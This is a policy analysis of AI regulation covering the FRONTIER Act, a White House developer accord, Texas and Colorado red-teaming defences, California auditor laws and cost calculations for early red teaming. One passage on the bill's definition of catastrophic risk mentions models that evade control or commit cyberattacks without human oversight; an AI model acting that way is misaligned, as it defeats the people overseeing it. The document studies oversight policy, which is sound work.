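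Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves, so two of them could pass different examinations and both claim to comply.

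NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among them. Meta and Nvidia publish weights but can monitor deployment only where they run the model themselves.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release. The later accord adds a role for company boards but, like the 2023 promise, gives the government no way to punish a company that breaks it.

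### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would make outside checks mandatory. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Seven weeks later, they introduced the draft's frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with different thresholds, two kinds of outside check and no expiry date.

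The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sort their developers by size, measured over the previous 36 months. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would also have to write and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed verifier. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that releases its model weights for free and earns too little to fall under California's law.

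In the yearly audit, the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own plan. A developer whose plan calls for one short red-team exercise would pass by running it. The auditor would have access to staff, records and systems. Neither side could have a financial stake in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

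The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough. It would report to the government and the developer at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this arrangement because it avoids fixing technical standards in law and can adapt as testing improves. But it also leaves the standard vague. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to measure both on the same scale, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same red-team results.

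Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Few organisations might be willing to do the work without some protection, but with immunity this broad, the main penalty for a careless assessment would be losing the licence.

The bill would have developers explain how they assess their models but prescribes no particular test. It mentions red teaming by name only in the clause on state law. The smallest developers would not need a safety plan, but if they had one, they would have to publish the results of any risk assessments made under it.

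### Open weights in the bill

The bill does not exempt open weights, and parts of it are stricter about them. If a developer first offers a model as a service and later releases the weights, the release can count as a "substantial modification". The developer would then have to publish a new report with its risk assessments if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to write the criteria for that within 180 days of enactment. A company that followed Z.ai's schedule for GLM-5.3 might have to report once when the service opened and again two weeks later.

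The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The order would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would apparently not bind someone running a previously downloaded copy who had no dealings with the developer.

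The bill is less clear than EU law about companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. It counts the original training run and later modifications together toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Read literally, this could make a start-up a frontier developer for lightly fine-tuning a very large open-weight model. The sponsors may have meant only developers who extend their own models, but the bill has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to settle this.

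Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes a test of marginal risk, but only for some dangers. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". That condition does not apply to the other dangers in the definition, which are cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. The definition also excludes information that anyone can find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another company's chatbot gives the same information. The developer might still argue that help with a weapon is publicly available if a model anyone can download provides it, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that argument works.

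### Which state laws would survive

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk (including the methods and results of red teaming), outside auditing, and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It may not block those laws, because a state could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acts is not "new".

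States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force too, because they fall outside the three areas.

Critics object that the federal rules might replace working state laws with something weaker. The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but a similar bill that displaced less state law and gave federal agencies somewhat stronger powers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia's complaint about the three-year freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The July text is worse from his point of view, since its limit on the states never expires. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants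 one harmonised standard and says that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses. That argument is weaker against frontier laws than against other state laws, because the thresholds in frontier laws already exclude small businesses.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the clause a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that nobody had published the full text. Some comparisons would be easy. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline. But if a state required audits of smaller developers and asked less of the auditors, somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

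None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as referral to committee on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what the new Congress would do about AI.

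Even if the bill passed quickly, large developers would have a year to publish their plans and complete a first audit. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first verifier, and the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules.

### Demands that return and demands that vanish

Disclosure has been the most lasting demand, perhaps because developers can meet it by publishing work they already do. Governments have also repeatedly proposed outside checks, with less success. Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, and the EU Code and the White House accord are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, which would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, has not passed. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

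| Demand | Where lawmakers or governments have made it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Run adversarial tests | EU AI Act | In force since August 2025 for models with systemic risk, open or closed |
| Report, document or publish test results | Order of October 2023, EU AI Act, California, FRONTIER Act | Order revoked; in force in the EU and California; federal bill pending |
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | California, New York, FRONTIER Act | In force in California; New York from January 2027; federal bill pending |
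| Have outsiders check | SB 1047, EU Code of Practice, White House accord, FRONTIER Act | SB 1047 vetoed; voluntary in the Code, with exceptions, and in the accord; federal bill pending |
| Report serious incidents | EU AI Act, California, New York, FRONTIER Act | In force in the EU and California; New York from January 2027; federal bill pending |
| Withhold or withdraw a dangerous model | SB 1047, first version of New York's act, EU AI Act, FRONTIER Act | Vetoed in California; dropped in New York; Commission has had the power since August 2026; federal bill pending |
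| Test high-risk systems before sale | EU AI Act | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Lighter duties for open-source models | EU AI Act | In force, but not for models with systemic risk |
| New risk report when a hosted model's weights come out | FRONTIER Act | Pending |

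## Whether testing protects a developer against changes in the law

A developer that red teams a model before any law requires it is paying for testing that may not count under later laws. One argument for testing anyway is that it is a hedge, since the developer accepts a known cost now to reduce a loss that may come later. This argument applies only where testing is still voluntary. The EU AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them.

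### What early testing has to be worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can spend $2 million on red teaming this year and that there is a 30% chance of a later law making such testing compulsory. Complying with that law would cost an unprepared developer $9 million in rushed work, delayed sales and penalties. If the developer has already tested its model, a share *f* of the early work counts under the law and reduces the $9 million by the same proportion. Whether the $2 million is worth spending as protection against the law therefore depends on how likely the law is, how much late compliance would cost and how large *f* is.

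Without early testing, the expected cost is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 million dollars. With early testing, it is 2 + 0.3 × 9 × (1 − *f*) million dollars, where *f* is the share of the work that counts under a rule that has not been written yet. Early testing is therefore cheaper on average only if *f* is greater than 2/(0.3 × 9), or about 0.74. The table shows the result if only half of the work counts.

| | No new duty (70% chance) | New duty (30% chance) | Expected cost |
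|---|---|---|---|
| No early testing | 0 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Early testing, half of which counts | 2 | 6.5 | 3.35 |

In this case testing raises the expected cost by $650,000 but cuts the worst case by $2.5 million, much as an insurance policy does. A large company that could absorb a loss of $9 million has no financial reason to buy this protection, but a start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost $7 million might sensibly pay for it. If less than two ninths of the work counts, testing makes even the worst case more expensive, because the developer spends $2 million to save less than that.

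The main reason to test is to find faults worth repairing under any law, and the calculation leaves out that benefit. Testing breaks even if half the work counts under the new law and the repairs save the developer an average of $650,000 in costs from complaints and lost customers.

The hedge argument also assumes that a new duty takes the developer by surprise. Lawmakers usually give notice. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give large developers a year to publish their plans and complete a first audit. If a year's notice let an unprepared developer limit its loss to $4 million, *f* would have to exceed 2/(0.3 × 4), or about 1.67, which is impossible because *f* can't exceed 1 even if all of the work counts. Long notice periods therefore weaken the argument considerably, even if the early tests are excellent.

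Testing could also protect a developer more directly if the law gave companies a defence for violations they found through red teaming. Texas and Colorado both enacted such a defence.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI systems with certain harmful intentions, such as to incite self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under it. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

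A court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through feedback from other people, testing (including red teaming), following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review process. Only the last item includes a further condition, placed immediately before "an internal review process", of substantial compliance with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By ordinary grammar, a company that finds a violation through red teaming does not also have to follow a framework.

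Law firms summarise the clause differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* puts the framework condition after a list of all four routes, so a reader could take it to apply to all of them. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) and Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* instead present discovery and compliance with a framework as separate defences. The table shows how much the difference matters for three imaginary companies.

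| Company | Framework needed only for internal review | Framework needed for every route | Framework is a defence by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the violation by red teaming and follows no framework | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Follows a framework and finds the violation in an internal review | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Follows a framework and never finds the violation | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |

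The reading in the first column fits the text best. If a framework were a defence by itself, the words "an internal review process" would be redundant, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. But a company cannot be sure how a Texas court will rule. The safest course is to do red teaming and follow a framework, so that a red-team finding counts under any of the three readings.

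The defence does not expressly require the company to repair what it finds, so read literally it would protect a company that discovered a violation and carried on as before. A court might well refuse to read it that way, and continuing after the discovery would be good evidence that the company intended the harm. Under another part of the law, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if within that time the company has cured the violation, documented how it did so and changed its policies to prevent another.

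A more serious limitation is that red teaming shows what a model can be made to do, while liability under the law depends on what the developer intended. A tester who tricks a chatbot into encouraging self-harm has not shown that the developer built it for that purpose, so there may be no violation to discover. The law separately protects a company when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way. The red-team defence might help a large company in which one team built something forbidden without the others knowing, but it adds little to the protection most developers already have.

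Testing records may be more useful as evidence of a developer's intent. A developer that looked for harmful behaviour and fixed it can more easily show that it did not want that behaviour. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, advise companies to record the intended purpose of each system and document their compliance with a risk framework. They expect the Texas law to expose many companies to investigation but few to punishment.

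### The Colorado defence

Colorado's defence was harder to qualify for but potentially more valuable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) protected a company only if it discovered and cured a violation as a result of user feedback, red teaming or an internal review. The company also had to otherwise comply with NIST's general AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an approved or equivalent framework. The company had to prove that it met these conditions, and it could use the defence only in actions brought by the attorney general, not in lawsuits under other laws.

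The act required developers and the companies that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Nobody had to prove that a company intended to discriminate, so testers could have found real violations, for example by submitting pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. The defence would have been useful to a company that found and removed such a difference, since each violation could cost up to $20,000, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

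The duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April and the Justice Department joined its side on 24 April. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement that the attorney general would not enforce the law while xAI prepared its case. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Enforcement had stopped before the duties were due to begin, so the red-team defence never protected anyone.

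The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, contains no such defence. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps to make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defence matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer and companies will need it less. That is a fair point about notices, since a company can easily tell whether it has sent one. But without the defence, red teaming no longer gives a company any particular legal benefit in Colorado.

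Developers of systems covered by the new law must describe known limitations and risks to the companies that use them, and early red-team findings can still supply much of that description. The law no longer requires annual impact assessments or a risk management programme, however, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon expect that many businesses had already adopted procedures they no longer need.

Suppose a company spent equal amounts on red teaming, a risk programme, an impact assessment and technical documentation. If all the documentation and half the red teaming count under the new law, the share of spending that counts, *f*, is 1.5/4, or about 0.38. In the invented example, that would be enough to reduce the worst case, but early testing would need about twice that share to pay for itself on average.

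The same company might recover more of its spending in Texas. NIST's general framework and its generative AI profile are companion documents, so a risk programme built for Colorado would help the company show in Texas that it follows a recognised framework. A developer can raise *f* by doing work that several laws require or using standards that several recognise, and by avoiding work that is useful under only one statute.

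Even the replacement law is not settled. The attorney general has to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked him in October 2026 to revisit his proposals, partly because companies would have so little time to prepare. The agreement with xAI also covers the replacement, but lawyers reading the same court order reached different deadlines for xAI's next motion, which could be months apart. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gave xAI until 11 June, whereas Mondaq counted the 28 days from the final adoption of the rules.

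### Findings as evidence against the developer

A company that tests its model creates a record of the model's flaws, which a regulator or an injured person may later obtain. The Texas attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics, its system's known limitations and any other relevant documents after receiving a complaint through his website. In Ferraro and Saber's example, a Texas company offers a language model made by a firm in another state, and a single unsworn complaint about the model could expose both companies to such a demand.

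Findings can also create new duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers to report discrimination risks to the attorney general and to known users of the system within 90 days of discovering them. Under the state's 2026 act, a company normally gets 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, but the attorney general does not have to offer this to a company that knowingly broke the law. A red-team report that managers received and ignored could help prove that the company broke the law knowingly.

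The 2026 act also preserves people's existing rights under product liability and other laws, and complying with the act is no defence to claims under those laws. A developer could meet every duty in the act and still be sued by someone who uses the developer's own tests as evidence.

Companies in the United States sometimes have lawyers commission sensitive tests, because legal privilege can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. But privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and a company that wants to use a red-team finding in its defence has to disclose it.

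Not testing is risky too. Colorado's 2024 act covered reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones, so a developer could not have escaped it by staying ignorant. An undetected fault can also go on harming people, and a court may ask why the developer never looked for it. A developer is in the worst position if it finds a serious fault, records it and does nothing.

Developers should therefore budget for repairs before they start testing. If the $2 million exercise has a 50% chance of finding a fault that costs $1 million to repair, the expected cost of testing is $2.5 million, and *f* in the invented example would have to exceed 0.93 for the hedge to pay for itself. This calculation overstates the cost of testing, because many of those faults would have needed repair eventually, often after they had hurt somebody.

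### Tests that go out of date

Delays in the law also reduce the value of early testing, because results go out of date. Suppose 90% of a test would count if the duty began today, and that this share falls by a fifth each year. It would drop below the 74% needed in the invented example after about ten and a half months. Colorado delayed its duties by 11 months, from February 2026 to January 2027, and also changed what they required.

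The success rate of a particular attack may be out of date within months, while the threat model, the grading rules and the software for running tests can last much longer. For a developer preparing for future laws, money is better spent on a repeatable testing process than on one impressive report.

Future rules may also cover something the developer never tested. Red teamers who spent a year trying to get a model to help with biological weapons would have learned almost nothing about whether a hiring tool discriminates. Colorado's law concerns decisions about individuals, whereas California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act concern catastrophic risks, so one exercise is unlikely to satisfy all three.

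Even within catastrophic risk, nobody can predict exactly how much testing regulators will demand. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable for their aim, necessary and not excessively burdensome. A demand for one more evaluation would fail the necessity test if a lighter measure worked equally well. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that regulators have no established method for deciding when an evaluation meets these conditions. They warn that the resulting rules could be too weak to protect people or too burdensome for developers.

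Developers can limit this problem by keeping the prompts, answers, exact model version, settings and number of attempts from their tests. If a new rule defines a successful attack differently, an old result such as "4% of attacks succeeded" is of little use alone, but someone can use these records to regrade the answers under the new definition. Colorado's 2026 act requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, which would help link an old result to the right model. Detailed records also give an opponent more evidence to use against the developer, so a developer should keep them with an account of what it repaired.

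### The market for assurance

A developer may hope that an outside audit will carry more legal weight than its own tests. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

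Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that California's laws do not require companies to obtain an audit to do business there, but that a voluntary audit can help mitigate a company's liability for harm caused by AI. This is closer to the protection developers want than anything in Colorado's new law, though it is weaker than immunity.

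The audits that the register covers examine whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find those controls adequate without trying to jailbreak the model, so a developer that wants evidence of how well a model resists attack still needs a red team. The developer should also check whether the auditor will examine the red team's methods or only confirm that the exercise took place.

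From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California must be on the register. Auditors must list their qualifications, describe their procedures and avoid financial or business ties that would impair their objectivity. They cannot review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Organisations that want a stronger credential can apply to become government-recognised verifiers. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

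These rules deal with obvious conflicts of interest, but they cannot guarantee that an auditor is good at finding faults. Suppose half of all AI products are sound. If a weak audit passes 95% of the sound products and 80% of the unsound ones, a product that passes has about a 54% chance of being sound, barely above the original 50%. A stricter audit that passes 90% of sound products and 20% of unsound ones raises the chance to about 82%. A buyer who sees only a certificate cannot tell how strict the audit was, and the developer who pays for the audit has a reason to choose the easier one.

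Laws can increase or reduce demand for better audits. When Colorado dropped its requirements for impact assessments and risk programmes, customers lost a reason to buy help with them. In California, by contrast, another law that Newsom signed in September requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

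Where the law does not require an audit, demand for one has to come from those who would bear the loss if a model failed, such as customers, boards of directors and insurers. They have good reason to want a strict audit, but only if they can judge its quality. A hospital buying a chatbot could require the supplier to disclose the attack methods, the number of attempts and any faults left unfixed. A consumer using the same chatbot cannot negotiate such terms, so a voluntary market is likely to protect large buyers better than the public.

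Registered auditors in California must keep their audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, far longer than most models stay in use. If a developer buys an audit to reduce its liability and then ignores the findings, those records could still be available as evidence after the model is retired.

### A closed developer, an open-weight developer and an adopter

The value of early testing depends heavily on what a company can still change after a new rule arrives. The next table repeats the calculation for three imaginary companies, again with a 30% chance of a new duty and with costs in millions of dollars.

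| Company | Cost of testing now | Loss if unprepared | Share that counts | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Open-weight developer | 2 | 9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.54 |
| Adopter of an open-weight model | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

The closed developer has the least reason to test purely as a hedge. It can wait until lawmakers publish a rule, then test the version in service and repair what it finds, so its loss if unprepared is smaller in the table. Its early results also lose value each time it changes the model. A 60-day period to cure violations is much more useful to a company that can update its service for every customer at once. The closed developer still has strong reasons to test now, because faults could harm users and some duties are already in force.

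An open-weight developer has to do its most important testing before release or during a staged release. If a later rule demands safeguards that the model lacks, the developer can do little about copies already downloaded, so the table assigns a large loss to an unprepared developer. The table also assumes that more of the developer's early testing counts, because an old report still describes the same published weights.

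State laws so far give a developer that gives its systems away some protection from liability for how others use them. The Texas law covers such systems, but it also protects the developer when other people misuse them. Under Colorado's 2026 act, a developer is not liable for discrimination if a company used its system in a way the developer neither intended nor advertised. Both protections apply whether or not the developer tested anything. Testing is therefore worth more as a hedge against future rules on catastrophic risk, which might treat the release of a dangerous model as a violation in itself.

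Companies that adopt another developer's model are the easiest to overlook. For example, a small recruitment company might download an open-weight model, train it on past job applications and sell it to employers as a tool for ranking candidates. Under Colorado's new law, the company is then a developer, because it has given the model a new purpose that affects decisions about people. It has to document the tool's training data, known risks and proper use. If the original developer did not market the model for hiring, it owes the company none of this documentation, and the company has to produce much of it from its own tests.

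The recruitment company cannot pass the legal risk back by contract either. The act voids any contract term between a developer and a user of its system that would shield either from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The company may buy insurance, and an insurer would have good reason to ask how it tested the tool.

The original developer's red-team report no longer describes the model after fine-tuning, and it probably contains nothing about ranking job applicants. The recruitment company should repeat the safety tests on its own version and test the finished tool with matched applications. Both tests are narrow enough to cost far less than red teaming a whole foundation model. If the company runs the tool on its own servers, it can fix faults and retest it, as the developer of a proprietary model can.

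Colorado removed the duty of care on algorithmic discrimination from its AI law, but the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to employers and the makers of their tools. If a test with matched applications shows that the recruitment company's tool marks down qualified women, it helps the company comply with existing law. The company therefore hardly needs to justify that test as a hedge against changes in the law.
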